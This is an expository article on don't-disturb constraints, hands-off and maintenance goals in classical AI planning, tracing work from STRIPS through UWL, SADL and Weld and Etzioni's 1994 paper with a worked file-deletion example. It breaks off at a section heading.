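# Don't-disturb constraints and maintenance goals in classical planning

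## What a planner assumes and what its goal leaves open

In classical planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner receives a description of the current world, a list of available actions and a goal. It searches in advance for a sequence of actions that ends in a world where the goal holds. The goal usually describes only a few features of that final world, so a plan may change anything the goal does not mention. Don't-disturb constraints and maintenance goals both narrow this freedom. A don't-disturb constraint is a condition that no action in the plan may make false where it was true at the start. A maintenance goal is a condition to keep true over a period, rather than one to reach.

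*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) introduced the term "dont-disturb" (without the apostrophe) and opened with two stories about agents that lack such a constraint. A construction robot fills a pothole as ordered, then leaves its equipment on the road among spilled oil and lumps of tar, in the middle of traffic. A "softbot" (a software robot), ordered to bring disk use below 90%, does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files that nobody had backed up to tape.

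Both agents reached their goals without malfunctioning, and both plans were correct by the ordinary definition of a plan. The trouble comes from that definition and from a convention about actions that planning researchers adopted around 1970 for good reasons.

### States, actions and goals

Classical planning makes strong simplifying assumptions: the planner has complete and correct information about the initial state, only its own actions change the world, and each action happens in one indivisible step with a fully predictable result. Weld and Etzioni kept all of these assumptions.

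The usual notation descends from STRIPS, a planner that Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described while working at the Stanford Research Institute. They built it for a mobile robot that pushed boxes from room to room. As Fikes and Nilsson recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), the robot was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, and its camera shook so much in motion that people called it Shakey. The original program stored the world as formulas of first-order logic and used a theorem prover to check whether an action was applicable. Most later work uses a simpler version. In the form that Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), set out, a STRIPS problem has four parts:

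- *F*, a finite set of fluents. A fluent is a fact about the world that actions can make true or false.
- *I*, the initial state, which is the set of fluents true at the start. Any fluent missing from the set counts as false.
- *A*, a finite set of actions. Each action *a* has a precondition list Pre(*a*), an add list Add(*a*) and a delete list Del(*a*).
- *G*, the goal, which is a set of fluents that have to be true at the end.

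An action is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains everything in Pre(*a*). Its result is

new state = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*),

that is, the old state minus the deletes, plus the adds. Fikes and Nilsson's own example was `push(k, m, n)`, which pushes object *k* from place *m* to place *n*. It requires the robot and the object both to be at *m*, deletes those two facts, and adds that both are at *n*. A plan is any sequence of applicable actions whose last state contains all of *G*. There is no further clause about the fluents outside *G*.

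A small world adapted from Weld and Etzioni's disk story makes this concrete. A disk is 96% full. It holds two large files, `paper.tex`, of which no other copy exists, and `old.log`, which is already on tape. Each file takes up 10% of the disk, or 8% after compression. Five actions are available for either file *f*:

| Action | Requires | Makes false | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm(f)` | `exists(f)` | `exists(f)`, `compressed(f)` | `disk-low` |
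| `archive(f)` | `exists(f)` | – | `on-tape(f)` |
| `compress(f)` | `exists(f)`, not `compressed(f)` | – | `compressed(f)` |
| `uncompress(f)` | `exists(f)`, `compressed(f)` | `compressed(f)` | – |
| `print(f)` | `exists(f)`, not `compressed(f)` | – | `printed(f)` |

The fluent `disk-low` means that disk use is below 90%. (Two of the preconditions contain a "not", which is a common and harmless extension of the strict definition.) The initial state is {`exists(paper.tex)`, `exists(old.log)`, `on-tape(old.log)`} and the goal is {`disk-low`}. Compressing both files only reduces disk use to 92%, so the goal requires a deletion. Deleting either file reduces disk use to 86%.

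### What an action leaves alone

The logical descriptions that came before add and delete lists were far clumsier. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that some strategy will achieve its goal. In one of their test cases, a person looks up someone's number in the phone book and dials it. The premises are that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, and that the other person is listed in the book and is at home. From these, the program should be able to prove that the two will talk.

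The proof fails because its premises describe the situation before the caller opens the phone book, and they don't establish that the caller still has a telephone afterwards or that the other person is still at home. McCarthy and Hayes fixed the proof by writing both facts into the rule for looking up numbers, but admitted that the additions were "quite ad hoc". They also saw that the fix would scale badly, since with *n* actions and *m* fluents, one might have to write *mn* statements that a given action does not change a given fluent. They called this the frame problem, which is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact.

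Even in the small file world, actions leave most fluents unchanged. The world has ten actions (five for each file) and nine fluents (four for each file, plus `disk-low`), which makes 90 pairs of an action and a fluent. The table accounts for 14 of those pairs. A plain logical description would need a statement for each of the other 76, such as "archiving `old.log` does not delete `paper.tex`". With a thousand files there would be 5,000 actions and 4,001 fluents, or about 20 million pairs, and the action would affect the fluent in only 7,000 of them. General rules with variables, such as "archiving one file never deletes another", greatly reduce the number of statements, but the author still has to check every kind of action against every kind of fluent.

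McCarthy and Hayes sketched a solution in the same paper, which was to describe an action by the fluents it changes and presume all the others unchanged. STRIPS used that idea. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson called the rule that an action affects only what its add and delete lists mention the "STRIPS assumption". The transition rule above builds in this assumption, since anything in *s* that is not in Del(*a*) carries over to the next state. The file world therefore needs only the 14 entries in the table and none of the 76 statements of non-change.

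The STRIPS assumption made planning more practical. An earlier planner by Cordell Green, also written for the Stanford Research Institute's robot, relied entirely on theorem proving, and Fikes and Nilsson blamed the frame problem for its failure on nontrivial tasks. They reported that STRIPS found a four-action plan for a robot to bring three boxes together, while Green's program had solved only a simpler version that needed two actions. But in 1993 they described their answer to the frame problem as "vague and flawed", and credited Vladimir Lifschitz with making it precise years after STRIPS.

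Logicians eventually found their own solutions to the frame problem. Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2001), in *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, recount that the problem was one of the defects that made logic-based planning lose followers to STRIPS, and that the approach revived once solutions appeared. In their own planning language, the user can declare a fluent "inertial", which adds a default rule: if the fluent held in the previous state, and nothing establishes that it is now false, it still holds. This takes one line per kind of fluent, however many actions there are.

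The assumption means that whoever writes the lists must include ramifications, the indirect effects that follow from an action's direct effects. For example, `rm` directly removes a file and only indirectly lowers disk use, but its add list must still include `disk-low`. Weld and Etzioni, like most planning researchers of the time, required each action to list every change it makes and ruled out general laws from which a planner could derive the indirect ones.

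The STRIPS assumption applies to single actions, so it guarantees that `rm(old.log)` leaves `paper.tex` on the disk. It does not limit which actions go into the plan. If the goal requires free disk space, the planner can use `rm(paper.tex)` instead.

### Causal links and threats

A planner protects some facts while it builds a plan, and Weld and Etzioni based their method on that protection. They worked with partial-order planners, which add actions and ordering constraints to an unfinished plan and fix the order of two actions only where they must.

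Such a planner begins with two dummy actions. *Start* comes first and has the initial state as its effects, and *End* comes last and has the goal as its preconditions. The planner picks an open precondition, meaning one that no action has been chosen to supply, and finds an action that makes it true, either one already in the plan or a new one. It then adds a causal link, which records that the first action supplies that fact to the second. A new action usually has preconditions too, so the list of open preconditions can grow before it shrinks. The plan is complete when every precondition has a link and no action can undo a linked fact before it is used.

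A threat to a causal link is another action in the plan that could fall between the link's two ends and make the linked fact false. Suppose the user of the file world asks for `disk-low` and `on-tape(paper.tex)`, and the planner picks `rm(paper.tex)` to achieve `disk-low`. To achieve `on-tape(paper.tex)`, it adds `archive(paper.tex)`, which needs the file to exist. *Start* supplies that fact, so the planner records a causal link from *start* to `archive(paper.tex)` labelled `exists(paper.tex)`. The action `rm(paper.tex)` threatens this link because it deletes `exists(paper.tex)`, and nothing in the plan yet stops it from running before `archive(paper.tex)`.

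One answer to a threat is to order the threatening action earlier, before the supplier of the fact. Here the supplier is *start*, and nothing can come before *start*. Another is to order it later, after the action that uses the fact. That works: the planner adds the constraint that `archive(paper.tex)` precedes `rm(paper.tex)`, and the result is a sensible plan. (Had the planner picked `rm(old.log)` to free the space, there would have been no threat, and the two actions could have stayed unordered.)

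Some threats cannot be resolved by either kind of reordering, but the planner can resolve a few of these by a third method, called confrontation. It works by blocking a conditional effect, which an action has only if some further condition is true just before it. In the textbook example, moving a briefcase from home to the office always changes the briefcase's location, but changes a paycheck's location only if the paycheck is inside. Suppose the paycheck starts inside the briefcase at home, and the goal is to have the briefcase at the office and the paycheck at home. The planner links the paycheck's location from *start* to *end*, because the paycheck is already at home. The move threatens that link, and it can go neither before *start* nor after *end*. The planner therefore adds a precondition to the move, that the paycheck is not in the briefcase, and satisfies it by inserting an action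 that takes the paycheck out. Confrontation doesn't help against `rm`, whose effects are all unconditional.

These mechanisms protect a fact only while a later step in the plan needs it. In the archiving example, `paper.tex` is safe until it is on tape, because `archive` uses it. After that, the only link that involves the file's existence is the one to `rm`, which deletes it.

This narrowness is also a large part of why the method is fast. A planner that works backwards from the goal only has to consider actions that supply a fact some precondition requires. If the goal mentions a small fraction of the fluents, as most goals do, the planner can ignore most of the applicable actions.

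### Two deletions that count the same

With the original goal, {`disk-low`}, the search in the file world is very short. *End* needs `disk-low`, and two actions supply it, `rm(paper.tex)` and `rm(old.log)`. Each needs its file to exist, and *start* supplies that. Whichever the planner picks, it has a complete plan after two causal links, with no threats. The final states are:

- after `rm(paper.tex)`: `exists(old.log)`, `on-tape(old.log)`, `disk-low`
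- after `rm(old.log)`: `exists(paper.tex)`, `on-tape(old.log)`, `disk-low`

The first outcome is a disaster for the person who wrote the paper, while the second is routine cleanup. Both states contain `disk-low`, which is all the goal requires, so the planner's choice between them may depend on which file is listed first in the problem description. Nine fluents allow 512 states, and the 256 that contain `disk-low` all satisfy the goal, including those in which both files are gone.

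Asking for the shortest plan does not protect `paper.tex`. It rules out deleting both files, but deleting either file alone takes one action, so those two plans tie. Copying `paper.tex` to tape before deleting it takes two actions, so this safer plan ranks below deleting the file without a copy.

One of the earliest examples is in Fikes and Nilsson's 1971 paper, where one of the three tasks was to turn on a light switch too high for the robot to reach. In the plan that STRIPS returned, the robot goes to a box, climbs on and off it, pushes it to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. Fikes and Nilsson called the solution non-optimal, presumably because of the pointless first climb. The plan also leaves the box under the switch with the robot standing on it. The goal required only that the light be on, so this was allowed, and Fikes and Nilsson did not comment on it.

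One obvious fix is to put more in the goal. If the user asks for `disk-low` and `exists(paper.tex)`, the planner has to link the file's existence from *start* to *end*. `rm(paper.tex)` then threatens that link wherever it is ordered, so the planner can only delete `old.log`. This is easy with two files, but with a thousand the user again has to write out everything that should stay the same, which is the frame problem moved into the goal.

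Another repair is to rank outcomes with a utility function, which gives every state of the world a value and could record that losing the paper is far worse than losing the log. Weld and Etzioni considered this and decided against it because it would take too much computation. A planner with a utility function has to look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. Finding any plan is already hard. Eiter and colleagues note that planning in STRIPS-like systems is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomially growing memory and unlimited time. Weld and Etzioni therefore kept an agent that accepts any plan that reaches its goals, and looked for constraints it could check quickly while planning.

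Both repairs work only if the description of the world includes the difference that matters. Klassen and colleagues suspect that this is why classical planning researchers paid so little attention to incomplete goals. People usually design planning domains by hand for one specific task, and often leave out the symbols needed to represent many side effects, which are changes that a plan causes but that are not part of its goal. The file world includes `on-tape` because somebody expected it to matter. Without that fluent, the states after the two deletions would differ only in which file was gone, and no constraint using the remaining fluents could express that only one of the files had a copy.

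## Protected facts and hands-off goals

Planners began to protect facts in the 1970s because their later steps kept undoing earlier ones. In one puzzle with three toy blocks, for example, block C sits on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that works on the two halves of the goal one at a time might move C to the table and put A on B. It then has to lift A off again to put B on C. *Interacting Goals and Their Use* (Tate, 1975) also used a block-stacking task to show that the problem solvers of the time could not handle certain interactions between goals.

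Gerald Sussman's program HACKER wrote and debugged its own procedures for stacking blocks. It marked a subgoal as protected once it had achieved it, and treated a step that would undo it too soon as a bug. Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH (1977) used a table instead. According to Luria's *Expressing Concern* (1987), NOAH rebuilt this table each time it added an action, listing every precondition that more than one step made true or false. If one step deleted a fact that another step needed, NOAH put the step that needed the fact first. Tate's planner Nonlin (1977), which planned jobs such as building a house or overhauling a turbine, recorded which step supplied a fact and which steps relied on it. In *Leap Before You Look*, Golden (1998) credits Tate's 1977 work as the source of the causal link.

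These mechanisms protect only the facts that later steps in the plan need. In the blocks puzzle, the planner has to take C off A and may put it anywhere, including on a neighbouring stack that somebody wanted left alone. No later step needs the top of that stack to be clear, so none of the mechanisms keeps it clear.

### Conflicts with goals that nobody stated

Most planners of the time received their goals from outside. In *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, Wilensky (1981) wanted a planner to infer some goals itself, including the goal of avoiding harm from its own plans. In his design, one component proposes a plan and another simulates it in a hypothetical world. A "goal detector" with access to the planner's likes and dislikes then checks that world for problems.

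Suppose the planner's goal is to fetch a newspaper lying outside in the rain, an example Wilensky had used in 1978. In the simulation the planner gets wet, so the detector adds the goal of staying dry, which conflicts with fetching the paper. The planner then treats resolving the conflict as a separate planning problem. If it finds no solution, it drops the less valuable goal.

Wilensky's planner used its own preferences, but Marc Luria, working on the same group's UNIX Consultant, had to consider the user's. The Consultant answered questions about the UNIX operating system in English, and its planner, KIP, chose the commands to recommend. When a user asked how to move the file `paul` to the file `mary`, the Consultant recommended typing `mv paul mary` and warned that the command would delete `mary` if it already existed.

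The user had not mentioned wanting to keep `mary`. KIP's knowledge base contained a general *interest* in preserving the contents of one's files, which Luria distinguished from a *goal*, such as preserving the contents of one particular file. KIP inferred the goal only when a plan threatened the interest, so it could protect `mary` without a list of every file the user wanted to keep. Luria thought that extending NOAH's table to cover all of a user's goals would take too much computation and would wrongly assume that the planner had those goals in advance.

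Each "concern" stored in KIP also had a number from one to ten, which reflected how likely the problem was and how much it would matter. KIP ignored minor concerns, usually passed moderate ones on to the user as caveats, and changed or replaced the plan if a concern was serious.

Luria still had to enter the concerns himself, drawing on his own experience of UNIX and that of colleagues. Each stored conflict connected an effect of a plan to the interest it threatened. A command whose danger nobody had recorded would produce no warning. Such gaps mattered less in the Consultant than they would in an autonomous agent, because the Consultant only gave advice and a person still had to type the command. Weld and Etzioni name Wilensky's work on goal conflict, and the fuller treatment in Luria's 1988 dissertation, as a precursor of their dont-disturb constraint.

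Mark Drummond's behavioural constraints (1989), which Weld and Etzioni also discuss, require a condition to be true over a particular interval. A user might demand, for instance, that disk use stay below 97% throughout the nightly backup. A causal link covers an interval too, but the plan's own steps determine when it starts and ends. A behavioural constraint can also require work. If disk use is at 98% when the backup is due, the agent has to reduce it first, whereas an agent that merely had to leave the disk alone could do nothing. (Weld and Etzioni avoided this obligation partly because such demands can contradict one another, and later planners expressed conditions over time in temporal logic.)

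### Finding out without changing the answer

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built a softbot that issued UNIX commands itself. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal called it Rodney in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, which they first circulated in 1992. Its tasks included compressing large files at midnight and watching a bulletin board for posts about bicycles. No agent could have the names of all the files on all the machines it could reach, so Rodney could not start from the complete description of the world that classical planning assumes. Many of its commands only gathered information, such as `ls`, which lists the files in a directory.

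Etzioni, Hanks, Weld and colleagues (1992), in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information*, specified UWL, a planning language for such agents. In UWL a fluent can be true, false or unknown, and an action's description separates the effects the action causes from those the agent observes by performing it. Renaming a file causes a change, while counting its characters with `wc` returns a number that the planner cannot know until it has run the command.

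An ordinary goal becomes ambiguous once a planner can plan to learn something. Suppose Rodney has to find the file named `core-dump`, and treats this as a classical goal that some file must have that name at the end. It can search the disk until it finds one, or it can rename `paper.tex` to `core-dump`, which also achieves the goal and may well be quicker. But if the user then deletes the file named `core-dump`, the paper is gone. Etzioni and colleagues use this example in the softbot report and draw a general rule from it. If a description is meant to identify a particular object, the planner must not change the world so that some other object fits the description.

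UWL therefore lets the user attach one of three annotations to a goal about a fact *P*:

- `satisfy` asks for *P* to be true, and the planner may achieve this by any means, whether it changes the world or only looks.
- `find-out` asks the planner to determine that *P* is true without changing *P* in the process. Rodney usually did this by allowing only observations to achieve the goal.
- `hands-off` asks for nothing to be achieved or learned. It forbids the plan to change *P*.

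Action preconditions have annotations too. To count the words in a file with `wc`, Rodney needs to know the file's name and directory. Both preconditions are marked `find-out`, so it cannot rename or move a file to meet them. Two other preconditions, that the file is readable and that Rodney is working in the right directory, are marked `satisfy`. Changing the working directory is harmless, but because the `find-out` annotations protect only the file's name and location, Rodney could also change the permissions on a private file to count its words, and the `wc` description doesn't require it to change them back.

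A `hands-off` goal can cover those other properties. Etzioni and colleagues give the example of a goal that prevents Rodney from deleting any files. It contains a variable in place of a file name, so it applies even to files that Rodney has not discovered yet. Adding each file's existence to the goal would not work, because nobody has the full list of files.

The protection matters more for Rodney than for a planner that finishes planning before it acts. Rodney executed some steps while still planning, and backtracked to an earlier choice when a line of planning failed. Backtracking cannot restore a file that Rodney has already deleted. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) raised this difficulty for a later softbot planner called XII, noting that exploring part of the search space with an irreversible command such as `rm` may make a previously solvable goal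 unsolvable.

A ban on all deletions is too broad, though. In the small file world of `paper.tex` and `old.log`, only a deletion can reduce disk use below 90%, so this `hands-off` goal leaves the planner with no plan, even though `old.log` is safely on tape. A `hands-off` goal on the existence of `paper.tex` alone correctly leads the planner to delete `old.log`. An intermediate rule that forbids deleting any file without a copy on tape does not fit the form that Etzioni and colleagues show, in which `hands-off` applies to a single fact with no exceptions.

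XII extended protection to the agent's knowledge. Suppose the agent needs to know the lengths of all the files in the directory `/papers`, and runs `ls -la` to find out. If it then compresses one of the files, it no longer knows that file's length. Golden and colleagues treated this as a threat to a causal link whose label is a piece of knowledge. The planner can remove the threat by reordering the steps or by making sure that the compressed file is not in `/papers`. Moving a new file into the directory is also a threat, because its length may be unknown, but the planner can respond by looking up the length. These links don't protect a user's preference that the files stay uncompressed.

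### The old name and the new one

Some requests require an agent to learn a fact and then change it. Golden gives the example of finding the file currently named `paper.tex` and renaming it `kr.tex`. A `find-out` goal fits this request badly because it protects the name that the user wants changed. Two `satisfy` goals are no better, since they would require the file to have both names at the end.

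Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, dealt with such requests in SADL, a language that built on UWL, by adding the annotation `initially`. A goal `initially(P)` concerns the moment when the user gives the goal. By the time the agent finishes, it has to know whether *P* was true at that moment. In SADL the request becomes

initially(name(*f*, `paper.tex`)) ∧ satisfy(name(*f*, `kr.tex`)),

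where *f* stands for the same file in both parts. PUCCINI, the planner that Golden described in 1998 as a successor to XII, used SADL for its goals and actions.

In a correct plan, the softbot first lists the directory and observes which file is named `paper.tex`. This settles the `initially` part because no names have changed since the user made the request. The softbot then renames that file `kr.tex`, which achieves the `satisfy` part. It cannot instead rename `old.log` to `paper.tex` and then to `kr.tex`, because no action that changes a file's name can achieve the `initially` part. Golden explains that such an action only obscures the initial value. The name therefore needs protection only from the request until the softbot has read it, after which the softbot can change it.

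SADL kept the `hands-off` annotation for facts that should not change. Golden calls it a maintenance goal that prohibits the agent from changing the fluent. This is a narrow kind of maintenance, since the agent can comply by doing nothing. Rodney could also accept the task of keeping all files in a shared directory readable by a group, which may require action whenever somebody adds a file.

The renaming example also shows how much the user still has to specify. Suppose another file is already named `kr.tex`. As in KIP's warning about `mary`, `mv` deletes a file that already has the new name. Neither part of the SADL goal protects that older file, so a plan could overwrite it and still satisfy the goal. Adding a `hands-off` goal on the existence of files would prevent this. The planner might then rename the older `kr.tex` to move it out of the way, which the user may not want either, and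 the user would need another annotation to forbid that.

Golden's paper contains another example, though he uses it to make a point about preconditions. A softbot has to compress one file, `aips.tex`, and runs `compress /papers/*`, which compresses every file in `/papers`. This achieves the goal if `aips.tex` is in that directory. To protect the other files, the user would have had to think of them when making the request.

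Both UWL and SADL attach the annotations to individual goals, so the protection lasts only as long as the request that contains it. A user who wants `paper.tex` kept through ten jobs has to put the `hands-off` goal into all ten, including those that seem unrelated to the paper.

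## The dont-disturb constraint of 1994

A user states a dont-disturb constraint once, and it then applies to every request. Weld and Etzioni meant it for conditions so hazardous that an agent should never cause them. Their examples were deleting LaTeX files and handling a gun. They called an agent *safe* if it guarantees to respect all of its dont-disturb constraints.

These constraints also take priority over the user's orders. If the softbot can free disk space only by deleting valuable LaTeX files, it should refuse the request. Weld and Etzioni borrowed this ranking from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. His First Law of Robotics, from 1942, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. His Second Law requires robots to obey human orders unless an order conflicts with the First. Weld and Etzioni let the user specify which conditions to protect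 rather than attempt a general definition of harm. The dont-disturb constraint defines precisely what protecting those conditions means.

### Constraints instead of utilities

With constraints, the planner can judge each candidate plan by itself, so it doesn't have to search for the best plan as it would with a utility function. But the agent can't make trade-offs. With a utility function, a user could rank an urgent job above a scratch file and a dissertation above the job. A ban on deleting files protects the scratch file and the dissertation equally, unless the user words it to exempt scratch files. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that their constraints are less expressive than utility functions, and they left open whether an agent could handle trade-offs without computationally demanding decision-theoretic methods.

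Weld and Etzioni also considered a general temporal logic, a formal language for stating what is true at what times. It could express much more than dont-disturb, for instance that a file may be missing for up to an hour. But the agent would have to prove each action harmless before taking it, which they judged computationally intractable. Two planners of the time, ILP and ZENO (which Weld had helped build), could already work with goals about periods of time, but Weld and Etzioni thought both were too inefficient for their needs.

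Another option was to replace planning with agents that react directly to their surroundings, which some researchers had built. An engineer could try to design those reactions to be safe, but would have to check the design against every goal the agent might receive and rework it for every user with a different idea of harm. A planner with dont-disturb constraints takes both the goal and the user's idea of harm as input, so a change in either requires no redesign.

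*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) later combined constraints with utilities. Its agents used Markov decision processes, in which actions have uncertain results and the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest expected reward. Pynadath and Tambe defined four types of safety constraint that forbid or require certain behaviour, and modified the standard algorithms to obey them. They proved the new algorithm correct and reported results from a real-world deployment. The agent uses rewards to choose among the behaviours that the constraints allow, but this means it is again looking for an optimum, which Weld and Etzioni had tried to avoid.

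### The definition

The definition makes the usual assumptions of classical planning, including complete knowledge of the initial state, but Weld and Etzioni allowed more complex actions than STRIPS does. Their action language was like that of UCPOP, a partial-order planner that Penberthy and Weld (1992) proved sound (every plan it returns works) and complete (it can find a plan if one exists). In this language, an action can have conditional effects, and one effect can apply to many objects at once, as when moving a briefcase moves everything inside it.

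A dont-disturb constraint takes a single logical sentence *C*, which may contain variables but no function symbols. Weld and Etzioni's main example protects files that have no copy on tape. In the notation of the file world, it is

dont-disturb(`on-tape(f)` ∨ `exists(f)`).

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the sentence is true of a file that is on tape, on the disk, or both. Deleting a file from the disk makes the sentence false only if the file has no tape copy. This rule did not fit the form of UWL's `hands-off` goals.

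For the formal definition, suppose the agent can carry out a sequence of *n* actions from the initial state *W*₀, and let *W*ⱼ be the state after the *j*-th action. The sequence satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every substitution θ,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ.

A substitution replaces the variables with particular objects, so *C*θ might be a statement about `paper.tex` alone. The symbol ⊨ means "entails". A complete description of a state entails exactly the statements that are true in that state. A partial-order plan has to satisfy the condition in every order of its actions that it allows.

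Because the formula covers every *j*, a plan may not break the condition even briefly. Under dont-disturb(`compressed(f)`), the agent could not uncompress a file in order to print it, even if it compressed the file again straight afterwards. (Weld and Etzioni provided restore constraints for such cases.)

The formula exempts anything that violates *C* at the start. In one of Weld and Etzioni's examples, *C* specifies that all of Gore's files are read-protected, but his `.plan` file is already readable. The agent may not make any of his other files readable, but it doesn't have to protect `.plan`. The exemption covers only `.plan` because the formula applies to each file separately. If *C* were a single statement about all of Gore's files, the readable `.plan` would make it false at the start, and the constraint would protect none of them.

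Weld and Etzioni also state the rule in words, saying that none of the actions may make *C* false, which is slightly stricter than the formula. Suppose a plan creates a temporary file and later deletes it. The deletion makes the tape constraint's sentence false for that file, but the formula allows it because the file was neither on the disk nor on tape at the start. The formula is more useful here, since an agent should be able to delete its own temporary files. But if the agent leaves the file behind, the file is part of the initial state for the next job, and the constraint then protects it.

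The definition depends heavily on the assumption of complete information. If *W*₀ is an incomplete description that doesn't mention some file, it does not entail that the file exists, so the formula places no restriction on what happens to that file. An agent that ran `rm *` in a directory it had never listed could delete files there without breaking the constraint as defined. Etzioni's softbot Rodney worked with incomplete information, but the `hands-off` goals written for it did cover files it had not yet discovered. Weld and Etzioni wrote that the most important assumptions to weaken were complete information and a static world.

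### Why the constraints never conflict

An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, because nothing that was true at the start becomes false. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is therefore consistent, and the user can add more without checking for conflicts between them.

Constraints that must hold over an interval, such as Drummond's, come with no such guarantee. One might require a file to be readable during the nightly backup while another requires it to be unreadable. According to Weld and Etzioni, no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such constraints is consistent. They point to first-order satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula of first-order logic can be true. Any such formula can be turned into a constraint that must hold throughout some interval, and an agent can obey that constraint only if some possible state makes the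 formula true. A program that always detected inconsistent constraints would therefore decide satisfiability, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can.

The result applies to arbitrary first-order formulas. UCPOP assumes a fixed, finite set of objects, so a program could in principle check every state, but this would rarely be practical. With a thousand files, the file world has 2⁴⁰⁰¹ states.

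A consistent set of constraints may still make the user's goal impossible. In the file world, a ban on all deletions would do this, and the agent would have to refuse the job. The consistency argument also depends on a static world, where only the agent makes changes. If another user deletes `paper.tex` while the agent is doing something harmless, the formula counts the deletion as a violation by the agent's plan.

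Dont-disturb covers only half of Asimov's First Law. An agent that does nothing can't break the constraint, so the constraint never requires the agent to step in and prevent harm. Weld and Etzioni called an agent that does step in *vigilant*, and suggested giving dont-disturb an argument that specifies whose actions it covers. With the value `everyone`, the agent would try to prevent safety violations by anybody. They expected users to find this "extremely annoying", and worried that the agent might spend all its time looking for dangers and reject useful work.

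### A contradiction meant to freeze a fact

To show how permissive the definition is, Weld and Etzioni offer a constraint that looks contradictory:

dont-disturb(*P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*)),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They call it perfectly legal and claim that it forbids the agent to change the truth value of any instance of *P*.

Under the paper's definition, a dont-disturb constraint on *P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*) forbids nothing. The formula restricts later states only when *W*₀ entails the sentence, and *W*₀ never does, because no object can both have and lack the property *P*. If *P*(*x*) is `exists(x)`, an agent could delete every file on the disk without violating the constraint.

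The claim is correct if each half of the conjunction counts as a separate constraint. The constraint dont-disturb(*P*(*x*)) keeps *P* true wherever it was true at the start, and dont-disturb(¬*P*(*x*)) keeps it false wherever it was false. Together they prevent any change to *P*, as a `hands-off` goal would, and an agent that does nothing satisfies both. The error therefore doesn't affect the consistency argument.

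It does matter for more ordinary constraints. Suppose a user writes dont-disturb(`exists(paper.tex)` ∧ `on-tape(paper.tex)`) to protect both the paper and its tape copy. In the file world there is no tape copy yet, so the conjunction is false at the start, and the agent may delete the only copy under the definition. If the user instead writes a separate constraint for each condition, the one on `exists(paper.tex)` protects the file.

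### The violation test and the four repairs

The planner enforces the constraints while it builds the plan. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. A function called *violation* takes an effect *E* and a constraint's sentence *C*, and returns the circumstances in which *E* would break the constraint.

The function returns ¬`on-tape(paper.tex)` for the tape constraint and the effect ¬`exists(paper.tex)`, because deleting the file breaks the constraint only if the file isn't on tape. It would return *true* under the simpler constraint dont-disturb(`exists(f)`), because the deletion would always break that constraint. It returns *false* for the effect `disk-low`, meaning there is no conflict.

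Weld and Etzioni assume that the constraint is in conjunctive normal form, meaning clauses joined by "and", each made up of facts or negated facts joined by "or". This suggests that the function checks the clauses one at a time. If so, *P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*) would freeze *P* in practice. The effect ¬*P*(*a*) contradicts the clause *P*(*x*), which contains no other fact that could keep it true, so the function would return *true*. The planner would then be stricter than the definition, and would also protect the paper of the cautious user who joined two conditions with "and".

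If the function returns anything other than *false*, the planner has to use one of four repairs:

- *Disavow*: if *E* was already true in the initial state, add the action.
- *Confront*: if *E* is a conditional effect that depends on a condition *S*, add the action together with a new subgoal that *S* is false when the action runs.
- *Evade*: add the action together with a subgoal which ensures that the circumstances returned by *violation* do not hold after the action.
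- *Refuse*: do not add the action, and backtrack to find another way to achieve the subgoal.

Partial-order planners usually deal with a threat to a causal link by moving the threatening action outside the part of the plan between the link's two ends. Reordering alone cannot remove a threat to a dont-disturb constraint, because the constraint covers every state of the plan.

In the file world, suppose the planner needs `disk-low` and considers `rm(paper.tex)`. The test returns ¬`on-tape(paper.tex)`. The planner can't disavow the effect, because `paper.tex` exists at the start. It can't confront the effect either, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally. To evade it, the planner must ensure that the file is on tape after the deletion. It uses goal regression, which works out what must be true before an action for a given fact to be true after it. Since `rm` doesn't affect the tape, the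 copy must be there before the deletion. The planner therefore adds `on-tape(paper.tex)` as a subgoal, achieves it with `archive(paper.tex)`, and returns a plan that archives the paper and then deletes it.

The planner can also reject `rm(paper.tex)` and try `rm(old.log)`. The test returns a similar result for this action, but evasion takes no extra work because the log is on tape from the start, and the planner only has to record a causal link for that fact. Both remaining plans are sensible, and the plan that loses the paper has been ruled out.

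Regression matters when an action affects several facts in the constraint. An action that moved a file to tape would remove the disk copy and create the tape copy in one step, so nothing would have to be true beforehand. If an action destroyed both copies, the planner would have no way to evade the harm and would have to reject the action.

Confrontation is useful for commands such as `mv`. Suppose the user asks the agent to rename `paper.tex` to `kr.tex`, but a file named `kr.tex` already exists and has no copy on tape. `mv` deletes a file only if it already has the new name, so the deletion is a conditional effect. The planner can confront this effect by making sure that no file is called `kr.tex` when `mv` runs, for instance by renaming the older file. It can't delete the older file, because the constraint applies to that deletion too. It can also evade the harm by copying the older file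 to tape before `mv` overwrites it. Both approaches preserve the older file's contents, even though the user didn't mention them.

Confrontation was already part of UCPOP. Edwin Pednault, who designed the action language behind UCPOP, had computed all the conditions under which an action would preserve a given fact. Penberthy and Weld found that the resulting expressions were often unwieldy and that a planner seldom needed all the conditions. UCPOP instead considers only the effect that threatens the fact and adds the negation of that effect's condition.

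### A gap in disavowal

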